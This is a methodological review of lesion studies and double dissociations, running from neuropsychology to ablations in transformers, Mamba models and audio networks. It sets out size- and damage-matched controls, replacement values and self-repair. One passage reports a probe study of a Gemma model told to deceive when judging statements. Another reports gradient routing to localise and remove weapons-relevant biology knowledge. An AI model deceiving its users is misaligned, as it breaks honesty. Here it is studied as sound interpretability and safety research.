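Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that chance can produce both halves of a double dissociation. They damaged a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attribute the apparent double dissociations to the tails of a bell curve. Most lesions impair the two tasks about equally, but by chance a few impair the first task much more and a few impair the second much more. Someone who saw only these extreme cases would think the tasks had separate mechanisms.

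How easily this happens depends on how many lesions the researcher tries. For each random lesion, let the gap be the drop in accuracy on animals minus the drop on tools. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and p is the chance of a gap beyond a chosen size in one direction. The chance that n independent lesions include at least one such gap in each direction is

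P = 1 − 2(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − 2p)ⁿ.

| Random lesions | Chance of opposite gaps of at least 2σ | Chance of opposite gaps of at least 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% |

If σ is 10 points, a researcher who tries 100 random lesions will therefore probably find one that impairs performance on animals by 20 points more than on tools, and another that does the reverse. To have a 95% chance of finding a 30-point gap in each direction, the researcher would need about 2,700 lesions. Checking whether the gaps form a single bell curve takes a few hundred lesions, because even 220 should produce only about five gaps beyond 2σ on each side.

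Neuropsychologists can't do this calculation for published patients because nobody knows how many unremarkable patients went unreported. Plaut found that lesions of equal size in his network produced a range of results, and he gave a similar warning that a single case may not show the usual effect of that kind of damage. With an artificial network, however, researchers can report every lesion.

A bell curve does not rule out modules, because random lesions of intermixed animal and tool modules would also produce gaps that cluster around zero. If the gap from an extreme lesion came from the choice of pictures, it should shrink when the lesion is tested again on new ones. If the gap persists, removing the same units along with different randomly chosen ones shows whether the original units were responsible.

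### Weighing the evidence

Davies thinks much of this criticism attacks a claim few neuropsychologists made, since it is hard to find one who clearly treated the inference from double dissociation to modules as a rule of logic. No science can deduce an explanation from its data. Neuropsychologists infer modules as the best available explanation of a double dissociation. A network that produces the same pattern without modules adds a rival explanation, but it does not make the evidence worthless.

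The strength of the evidence depends on how many lesions are tested. Suppose a search would find opposite gaps of 2σ or more 90% of the time if the categories had separate modules. If they did not, and the bell curve above applied, ten random lesions would produce such a pair 4% of the time, so finding one would be over 20 times as likely with modules as without. With 100 lesions, the chance without modules rises to 81%, so the same finding would be only about 1.1 times as likely with modules and would hardly be evidence for them.

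Reading aloud, also Davies's main example, illustrates this weighing. The patient K.T. could read all regular and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. One explanation is that people have a module that applies spelling rules and another that stores whole words. Bullinaria reports that damaged single-route networks reproduce K.T.'s pattern, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but not W.B.'s. The modular explanation accounts for both patients and the single-route explanation only for K.T., so the pair supports modules here.

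It supports modules against that particular rival but doesn't show which modules they are. They might work side by side, or one might feed the other. Chater doubts that double dissociation can serve as a general principle, but he thinks W.B.'s case is a serious difficulty for some network models of reading. On his view, even one patient can be strong evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce the pattern.

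### Opposite failures from overlapping lesions

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) describes a double dissociation in which one lesion contains the other. Khemais trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to look up symbols. The network reads three pairs of symbols, then a marker and a query, and has to give the partner of the symbol the query stands for. After marker A, the query is the symbol itself. After marker B, the symbol is written in a fixed code that the network has to decode first. If 3 is paired with 7 and 3 is coded as 5, then "A 3" and "B 5" both require the answer 7.

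Khemais located the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that carried the difference between the two formats, then edited their weights to remove the directions in which their activity differed most. In one network, two of these lesions gave opposite results.

| Directions removed from | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | Decodes the symbol by mistake 93% of the time | 96.3% correct |
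| The same head and the feed-forward block in its layer | 99.7% correct | Fails to decode the symbol 97.7% of the time |

The head's direction is not necessary for format A, because the second lesion also removed it and the network then handled format A almost perfectly. The first lesion caused failures on that format only because the feed-forward block was still intact. This contradicts the premise that the remaining parts go on working as before, which the classical argument needs to conclude that the head serves format A and the feed-forward block serves format B.

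Khemais's theory explains how removing a shared component can make one format fail. Each input has a score, which is positive if the network takes the symbol literally and negative if it decodes it. The score should be positive for format A and negative for format B. If two matching inputs score +3 and −7, a lesion that removes the whole difference between them without changing their average makes both scores −2. The network now decodes both inputs, so it fails on A and stays correct on B. If the scores were +7 and −3 instead, both would become +2 and B would fail. In each case the removed component contributed equally to both formats, and the average of the original scores determined which one failed. Khemais calls this conditional collapse.

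Real lesions rarely meet those two conditions exactly, so he also derives what happens when they do not. If m is the average of the two original scores, q the average amount that the lesion subtracts from them, and u the difference between them that survives, then

score on A = m − q + u/2

score on B = m − q − u/2.

In the first example, m is −2. A lesion with q = −5 and u = 0 makes both scores +3, so the network takes every symbol literally and fails on B instead of A. Two lesions that both meet the conditions for a matching pair must make the network fail in the same way, so if the failures are opposite, at least one lesion does not meet them. In the network with opposite failures, it was the larger lesion that did not. The size of its q was 6.3, while the size of m was only 4.2, so the lesion pushed both scores past zero.

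Part of the imbalance may come from the order of processing. The feed-forward block receives the head's output, so damaging the head changes what the block computes even if the block's weights are intact. Across 39 lesions in five networks, Khemais found that the simple theory predicted the damaged network's answers less well when this kind of interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83).

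The clear reversal appeared in only one of the five networks. In another, the tested lesions caused up to 86% of the characteristic errors on format A but no more than 1% on B. A further network, trained on a different task, showed reversals on two of the 60 matched pairs of inputs tested. The networks were tiny, with four layers and a vocabulary of ten symbols, and a few components accounted for most of the difference between formats, so Bullinaria's warning about size applies. Because Khemais chose the directions for their role in telling the formats apart, we can't use the result to estimate how often random lesions would produce a reversal.

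After the smaller lesion, the network decoded symbols that needed no decoding, so it could still decode. After the larger one, it could still look up a symbol's partner. Both lesions had disabled the choice between two ways of reading the symbol without disabling the ability to use either. The network may still have a separate mechanism for decoding, and this pair of lesions is no evidence against one. Destroying that mechanism could also leave the network taking format B symbols literally, so a further test would be to restore the choice, for example by adding back the missing difference in the scores, and see whether correct decoding returns.

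## Choosing units, removing them and controlling for general damage

Most of the lesions described so far were either random or aimed at parts that a modeller had built in. To test whether a trained network has a module for animals, a researcher must decide which units might belong to it, what to replace them with, and which other lesions to compare the result with. Any of these choices can produce a performance gap between animals and tools in a network without modules, or hide such a gap in a network that has modules.

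### Finding candidate units

The obvious candidates are the units that respond most to animals. For units whose activations are never negative, a common measure is

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B),

where A is the unit's average response to animals and B its average response to everything else. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. Researchers can also use a localizer, a method from brain imaging. They run the network on two sets of inputs that ideally differ only in the category of interest, subtract the responses, and keep, say, the 1% of units with the largest difference.

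Both methods look only at what makes a unit active, so they may pick units that later layers ignore. Activation patching measures a unit's effect on the answer instead, by transplanting its activation from an input the network gets right into a corrupted version of that input and checking how much the probability of the right answer rises. This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with thousands of attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

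estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

The gradient is how fast the probability of the right answer changes, on the corrupted input, as the activation rises slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for every component. An attention head outputs many numbers, so the researcher multiplies each number's difference by its own gradient and adds up the products. Three invented units show what the formula picks out:

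| Unit | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Unit 1 has by far the largest difference in activity, but the network's answer doesn't depend on that unit. Unit 3 affects the answer but is equally active on both inputs, so it can't explain why the network gets only one of them right. A localizer would choose unit 1, while attribution patching would choose unit 2.

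The formula assumes that the effect is linear. If unit 1 had a gradient of 0.3, the formula would predict a rise in probability of 1.2, which is impossible. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared the formula's estimates with full activation patching for the attention heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The effect sizes agreed closely (r = 0.983), and the two methods' lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. Across all heads, however, the rank correlation was only 0.60, so the formula identified the strongest heads well but ranked the many weak ones less reliably.

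### Selectivity and importance

The most selective units in a network are often not the most important to its accuracy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested this in image classifiers by removing feature maps, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective feature maps tended to be less important (a correlation of −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit has little effect on overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes.

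These results are compatible, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage to one class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a lesion that eliminated the network's ability to recognize one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A search for an animal module therefore needs to measure each unit's importance separately for each category.

Removing one unit at a time can also understate the role of selective units if several of them carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) recounts that when Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively in 2018, the results suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. They found that networks do not need to learn selectivity, and that in some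 cases learning it makes them worse. Their experiment tests whether a network has to develop selective units, but not whether a network that already has them relies on them.

The gap between activity and importance also appears in much larger models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they contrasted ten stories about a false belief with ten about a false photograph, and for mathematics they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the least active units or random ones, repeating the random choice 15 times per model.

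Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control lesions did. On one set of maths problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. Removing the maths units also harmed performance on the belief tasks more than removing the belief units did.

The contrast may partly explain the result. Subtracting the responses to easy sums from the responses to hard ones cancels out any unit used equally for both, however important it is. The meaning of "least active" may also matter, because Jamaa and colleagues took their units from the outputs of whole transformer blocks, where activations can be negative. If the lowest-ranked units had strongly negative values, they were active, and setting them to zero was a large change.

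Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, had more success with selective units in an audio model. For each neuron, they calculated the share of clips in each class that made it active, rescaled these shares p to add up to 1, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p.

With four classes, a neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active for only one class, to 1.39, if it is equally active for all four. Kawamura and colleagues selected neurons with very low entropy. In recordings of acted emotions, 22 of the model's 36,864 neurons were specific to both anger and happiness. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on anger and happiness and changed accuracy on other emotions only slightly. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

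The result for music was less clear. The researchers removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, and reported better accuracy on country and pop rather than a loss on classical and jazz. The model had scored 100% on classical and jazz, so its margins may have been wide enough to absorb some damage without a drop in accuracy. The study also has no control lesion that caused as much overall damage as the targeted one.

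Several differences could explain why selective neurons mattered here and not in the language models. Kawamura and colleagues chose neurons by comparing each class with all the others, then tested them on those same classes. Jamaa and colleagues chose units using 20 short stories or a set of sums, but tested them on quite different benchmarks. Recognizing emotion in a voice may also depend on simpler cues than reasoning about beliefs does.

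Choosing components by their effect on the output works more consistently. Pinier and colleagues gave 17 language models sequences to complete, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Removing the 12.5% of heads that ranked highest on attribution patching reduced accuracy by 42.6 points more than removing random heads. The researchers also ranked heads by how closely their responses matched recordings of human brain activity on the same task. Removing the top heads in that ranking reduced accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than removing random ones. One family, the "novelty heads", attended to the symbol that appeared only once, which is also where people tended to look, but removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random ones.

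*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe reads and what a model uses. A Gemma model judged factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. The researchers split the activity of one layer into thousands of directions, called features. When they removed 16 features to which both the probe and the model's output were sensitive, 13% of the answers reversed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

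If a researcher uses attribution patching to select units that raise the probability of correct animal names, removing them should impair animal naming whether or not the network has modules. It is more informative to test whether the same units also matter for tools, so the researcher should calculate the units' attribution scores for both categories and test the lesion on new inputs.

### What to put in place of a unit

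Lesioning code can remove the wrong thing, so it is worth checking before interpreting any lesion. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in existing code for lesioning GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 attention heads in each layer. The model mixes the heads' outputs before passing them on, and the code zeroed a slice of the mixed result, which removed a little of every head instead of one whole head. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct lesion (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's corrected code includes tests that check that a lesion changes only the intended head's values and that undoing it restores the original output.

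Researchers next choose a value to replace the unit's activation, most often zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on a matched input from another category (a counterfactual activation). In a hypothetical example, a unit has an activation of 8 for every animal and 4 for every tool, and a later layer classifies the input as an animal if the value is above 6 and as a tool if it is below 6.

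| Replacement | Value the later layer receives | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 for animals, 4 for tools | All correct | All correct |
| Zero | 0 | All wrong | All correct |
| Average of the two categories | 6 | Guessing | Guessing |
| Counterfactual | 4 for animals, 8 for tools | All wrong | All wrong |

The unit is equally necessary for both categories, but setting it to zero produces a perfect category-specific failure, because zero is on the tool side of the threshold.

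Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. If a is the unit's normal activation on an input, m the midpoint between that and its activation on the matched input, and v the replacement value, their formula is equivalent to

dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the categories, and −1 swaps their values. In the example, setting the unit to zero is a dose of (0 − 6)/(8 − 6) = −3 for animals and (0 − 6)/(4 − 6) = +3 for tools. This pushes animals far past the normal tool value and exaggerates the difference that marks tools as tools. The unit is never at zero in normal operation, so the later layer may respond unpredictably.

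*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that replacing a component's output with its average avoids some of the unusual values that zeroing can produce. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats the output as a constant average plus a variation that depends on the input, so using the average removes only the variation, while zeroing removes both. In that paper's pilot tests, replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

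The average also depends on which inputs are used to compute it. If 90% of them are tools, the average in the example is 4.4 instead of 6. The later layer then classifies every input as a tool, and the false category-specific failure returns. The average should therefore give both categories equal weight.

Replacing a unit's activation with a counterfactual one, taken from a different input, keeps what the two inputs share and changes only what differs, but it also adds misleading information. If a network labels a horse as a hammer after such a swap, it has received a signal for "hammer", so the error doesn't show how the network would perform with no signal.

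The choice of replacement value can greatly change the size of an effect. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compressed memory forward through the text instead of attending to earlier words. They targeted channels that respond to the start of a text and measured the loss in nats, a logarithmic scale on which a rise of 0.69 halves the probability of the right token. In a small model, setting the gates of these channels to zero raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to random channels. When the gates were set to one, the difference was 26.62 nats. If a gap between animals and tools appears with only one replacement value, that value is a more likely cause than a module.

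### Controls for size and for damage

Suppose a lesion of the chosen units costs the network 50 points of accuracy on animals and 10 on tools. The 40-point difference looks highly specific, but a lesion elsewhere might also have impaired animals more. A size-matched control removes equally many randomly chosen units. A damage-matched control removes as many random units as it takes to cause the same overall loss as the targeted lesion. Invented results for all three might look like this:

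| Lesion | Loss on animals | Loss on tools | Difference | Specificity left after subtracting this control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 | 10 | 40 | |
| Size-matched random | 6 | 5 | 1 | 39 |
| Damage-matched random | 42 | 18 | 24 | 16 |

Nearly all the specificity remains after the size-matched control, but that control hardly damaged the network, so it can't show how heavy damage affects animals and tools. The targeted and damage-matched lesions both reduce performance by an average of 30 points. The damage-matched lesion removes random units, yet animals still do 24 points worse than tools, perhaps because their margins are thinner. Only 16 points of the targeted lesion's 40-point gap are therefore specific to the chosen units.

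A claim about a module needs both controls. Size-matching tests whether the chosen units matter more than an equal number of others, as the definition of a module requires. Damage-matching tests whether removing those units has a different pattern of effects from general damage.

The figure of 16 may be too low. A random lesion large enough to cause a 30-point drop probably removes some of the targeted units too, so if an animal module exists, the control damages it as well. Drawing the random units only from outside the targeted set avoids this.

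It may also be due to chance, since random lesions vary in their effects. If the differences after damage-matched lesions average 24 points with a standard deviation of 10, about 5% of them will reach 40. With a standard deviation of 3, almost none will. The researcher therefore needs many random lesions and should report the full spread of the differences.

Pinier and colleagues used damage-matched sets to test a claim about a representation rather than a gap between categories. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. They tested whether this happened because later heads lost information about the abstract pattern. Any lesion that lowers accuracy might degrade that information, so they searched for the number of random heads whose removal would lower the log-probability of the right answer equally.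 They settled on 25 heads and drew five random sets of that size.

After the targeted lesion, the later heads responded slightly more consistently to the same patterns across question formats (0.427, up from 0.401). The damage-matched lesions made them slightly less consistent (by 0.017 on average). After either kind of lesion, a classifier could still identify the pattern from the heads' activity every time, so the loss of accuracy did not come from losing this information.

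The match was imperfect, because removing the random sets reduced log-probability more (0.090 nats against 0.059) but accuracy less (3.8 points against 5.5). Lesions that match on one measure of damage can differ on another, so researchers should state which measure they matched and report the others.

Random units should also come from the same layers as the targeted ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this when removing 128, 256 or 512 attention heads from a model solving maths problems. The control lesion removed as many heads from each layer as the targeted lesion did, but chose different ones. In some late layers the selected heads were the majority, so the two sets had to overlap.

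The effect of removing heads can depend on which layers they are in. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads that best fitted the novelty profile, the Llama model's accuracy fell by 8 points. It fell by 15 points when they removed only 130 novelty heads, taken from roughly the same layers as their repetition heads. The random sets in their main comparison did not match the selected heads by layer, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of location.

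Even a size-matched control can reverse the interpretation of a trend. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a small language model in which part of each feed-forward layer computes logical operations such as "A and not B". Removing all these logic units raised the loss by 3.20 nats early in training and 5.16 at the end. Removing equally many ordinary units raised it by 1.11 and 4.63 nats, so the excess for the logic units shrank from 2.09 to 0.53. Without the control, the results would suggest that the model came to depend more on the logic units.

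Huang combined several of these precautions in a study of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated list of four words. Huang measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads on half the examples, then tested the five with the largest effects on the other half. The second test matters because some of the top five will have scored highly by luck. The chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the new examples, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect.

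This showed that the five heads mattered for copying, but not whether they mattered more for copying than for other tasks. Huang therefore subtracted their effect on arithmetic problems from their effect on copying, and compared the result with that for random heads. The evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was suggestive in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). These heads therefore passed a strict test of importance but failed the test of specificity, while the heads chosen in a smaller model, DistilGPT2, passed both.

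Huang used log-probability because GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so no lesion could have lowered its accuracy on them.

### Varying the dose

The effect of a lesion varies with its size, so a comparison at one size can catch one group of heads at its peak effect and another well before it. In the tests by Pinier and colleagues, the excess loss from removing the heads that mattered most peaked at 12.5% of heads, while the excess from removing brain-like heads peaked at 24.5%. At the largest sizes all differences disappear, because every ranking eventually removes every head. In the 70-billion-parameter model, removing the top 2.4% of heads by attribution patching took accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so larger lesions could not have reliably shown a gap between categories.

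Removing more features can produce a smaller effect. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the features that the probe and the model shared. The number of reversed True/False answers rose until they removed about 96 features, then fell. The rankings did not separate features that pushed towards "true" from those that pushed towards "false", so a long list contained both kinds. Suppose the model prefers "true" by a margin of 3. Removing two features that each contribute +2 changes the margin to −1 and reverses the answer. Removing a third that contributes −2 changes it to +1 and restores the original answer. A researcher who tested only the largest lesion would have underestimated how much the individual features matter.

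The model's answers remained valid and confident throughout, and it had not simply recovered or broken down at large doses. Tiwari and colleagues checked this at every step because a lesion that makes a model produce gibberish reveals little about the features removed.

Their lesion also biased answers toward "false". Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". A researcher who compared only the accuracy on true statements with the accuracy on false ones could mistake this bias for a category-specific failure.

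### Self-repair

When components are removed from a language model, the remaining ones often change their output within the same forward pass and make up for part of the loss. The methods described so far assume that the remaining components behave as before. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, and Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later studied it as self-repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

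Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair after a component is removed comes from later components following the same rule as before. Suppose one component adds 6 to the right answer's margin, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 2, leaving 4. Without the first component's signal, the later one subtracts nothing. The margin falls from 4 to 0, a loss of 4, although the first component contributed 6, so the later component appears to have repaired part of the damage.

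To test this, they had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. They expected each later component's contribution to follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is what it contributes independently and γ is its fixed response to the neurons. Of 81 later directions, 52 had a reliably negative γ, meaning that they pushed against the neurons' signal, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at others well, which is hard to square with a back-up that switches on only after damage. The rule held only for doses between −1 and 1, and the researchers had chosen directions with an obvious link to words for true and false, so other kinds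 of repair may work differently.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. With each removal, heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less, until almost no suppression remained, while back-up heads responded more strongly. Cutting only the direct link from the removed heads to the back-up heads did not reproduce that stronger response, so it must depend on less direct routes. The results give some evidence that a component that compensates only by reducing its suppression of the answer can offset a limited amount of damage, which is another reason to test more than one dose.

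Repair can also create a category-specific failure. Suppose a component contributes 6 to the margin for both animals and tools, but when it is removed, a backup supplies 5 for tools and nothing for animals. The network then can't name animals but can still name tools. This shows that the network can name tools without the component, but not that it normally does, as with Chater's example of picking fruit with the left hand. To measure the component's normal contribution, the researcher can hold all later components at the activations they had before the lesion. The margin then falls by 6 for both categories.

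### Removing directions

If many units each carry a little of the same information, removing any one of them may have no visible effect. Oskin found a unit that distinguished common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. When he instead removed the corresponding direction from the layer's output, and so from every unit that contributed to it, the loss was 148 times as large as when he removed a random direction of equal norm. Removing a direction that marked sentence boundaries made it 228 times as large.

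Removing a direction u of length 1 means replacing the activity a with

a − (a · u)u,

where a · u is how far the activity extends along u. A researcher who removed only single units from this model would have concluded that the distinction was unimportant. Part of the ratio may arise because a random direction usually carries much less of a layer's activity than a meaningful one does, so a comparison with directions that remove the same amount of activity would be stricter. The results also come from a single model with 125 million parameters.

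The controls described above apply to removing a direction for animals as well, with random directions in place of random units.

### More than one set with the same effect

More than one set of units can pass every test described so far. Jiang and Zhang looked for the heads that handle the start of a text in a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. They chose 254 heads whose gates responded specifically to the marker at the beginning. Removing these heads harmed predictions just after the marker far more than removing random heads did. But removing a second set, chosen only for having the highest activations, did at least as much harm, and the two sets shared only 13 heads.

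How the heads were removed mattered too. Suppressing the output of the specialised heads worsened performance by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, while changing the gate signal that had been used to identify them worsened it by at most 0.16 nats. The signal was therefore a good marker of important heads, but these heads mattered mostly because of something else they did.

If two different sets produce the same failure, removing them together helps to explain why. Suppose that removing everything relevant costs 50 points on animals:

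| Relation between sets A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive steps of one process | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each can replace the other | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Each supplies half the signal | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In the first row, both sets are necessary and neither is the whole mechanism. In the second, a researcher who tested only one set at a time would miss the mechanism. Margins can blur these patterns, because two small losses of signal may not affect accuracy until they occur together. It is therefore better to compare raw outputs. When Jiang and Zhang removed the specialised heads together with heads that responded to both the start marker and line breaks, the effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, so the two groups were not simply duplicates.

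### A checklist for lesion claims

These questions apply to any claim that removing certain components reveals a mechanism for one category.

| Question to ask | What remains possible if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers verify that the lesion changed only the intended components? | The software removed something else |
| Did they choose the components on different inputs from the ones they tested? | The components stood out by luck |
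| Do they report raw outputs and the actual answers for each category, as well as accuracy? | One category had thinner margins, or the network now favours one answer |
| Does the gap appear with more than one replacement value? | The inserted value itself favours a category |
| Did they compare the lesion with many random ones of the same size, in the same layers? | Any components in those layers would have mattered as much |
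| Did they also compare it with random lesions that caused the same overall loss? | General damage produces most of the gap |
| Does the gap keep its direction over several doses? | They picked the dose at which it happened to appear |
| Did they test other categories besides the two in the headline? | The components serve several categories, and the comparison category happened not to be one of them |
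| Did they check for self-repair, and remove groups of units or directions as well as single units? | Back-ups hid the components' normal role, or redundancy hid their importance |
| Did they look for a different set of components with the same effect? | They found one part of the mechanism, or one of several |

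## Testing lesion inference on systems whose structure is known

Nobody knows the real organisation of an ordinary trained network, so researchers have to check what lesions seem to reveal on systems that people designed. A reliable lesion test should find a module in a system built to have one, and should not find one in a system known to have none.

### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so every transistor could be simulated. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated chip could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors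 made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 transistors, or 11% of the total, were each needed for only one or two of the games, and some were needed for only one.

Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add two numbers, and every game is a list of instructions for the same parts. Suppose Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction when it starts and the other two games do not. Removing a transistor needed only for this instruction would stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other two, but it would also stop any further game that uses the instruction.

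This mistake is likely when there are few games to compare. If 20% of all games use the instruction, there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that neither of two comparison games does. With 20 comparison games, the chance that none does is about 1%.

Unlike a neural network, the chip reads each game from memory, so everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the memory, which the experiment left intact. Deleting part of the Donkey Kong program would have harmed only Donkey Kong. In a trained network, the weights hold both general operations and whatever the network has learnt about animals, so a lesion could remove something specific to animals. The experiment can show how lesions produce false positives, but not how often they miss a real module, because the transistors contain no module for any game.

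Jonas and Kording themselves point out that brains are noisier and more redundant than the chip, and they think a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation. Trained networks also tend to be more redundant than the chip, where 44% of the transistors are each necessary for all three games. But the chip should be easier to analyse than a brain because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

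Starting a game also involves many operations at once, which makes it a poor test of any one of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Larger lesions might help too. In a 2014 parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty video, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. Her inference is correct because the video card is a distinct component of the machine. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the console's whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they say that knowing where a function is located is not the same as understanding how it works. Their objection is a good reason not to treat a lesion result as a full explanation, though it matters less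 if the question is only whether a category has its own components.

### Networks trained to contain a module

Normally, every training example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked the training signal from chosen examples everywhere except in one part of selected layers. What the network learns from those examples should then end up mostly in that part.

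They first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and then reconstructs the image from it. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first half of the code and digits 5 to 9 only the second half, and a penalty kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. This is a stricter test than a lesion, because the new decoder could have learnt to use any trace of the other digits. But when an autoencoder is trained normally on one group of digits, its code also works well for the other group, which it has never seen, so ordinary training evidently produces a code that both groups can share.

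A module can cover more than the label used to create it. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined the training signal for the word "California" to a single number in the activity passed between layers. The words most closely tied to that number came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not confined the signal for any of them. A lesion to that number might therefore look like a failure on American places.

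A larger experiment shows how a lesion can fail to reveal a module that researchers deliberately built. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined the training signal for 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They removed these units and measured how much the model's loss rose. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on general text and up to 20 steps on two biology texts, and measured the loss again.

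| Test text | Rise in loss after the lesion | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the lesion, performance fell more on general text than on biology, so the units looked like a general resource. The rest of the model had probably come to rely on them, because the method stopped virology words from training other units in those layers but did not stop general text from training the reserved ones. After retraining, the remaining loss on biology was almost six times that on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement made little difference (0.171 instead of 0.182), so the lesion affected more than those words.

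The retraining may have created part of this gap, because 32 steps on general text would improve any model most on general text. Giving an ordinary model the same lesion and retraining would show how much of the gap comes from the reserved units.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with the problem during training. They applied the mask directly to the weights:

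change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient.

For text on the target topic, the mask was 0 for every weight outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved part off, which trained the rest of the network to work without it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. They then set the reserved part to zero and readjusted the model's output biases, because a lesion can raise the loss on Spanish simply by making all Spanish words improbable. The resulting model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on the same stories with 99% of the Spanish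 removed.

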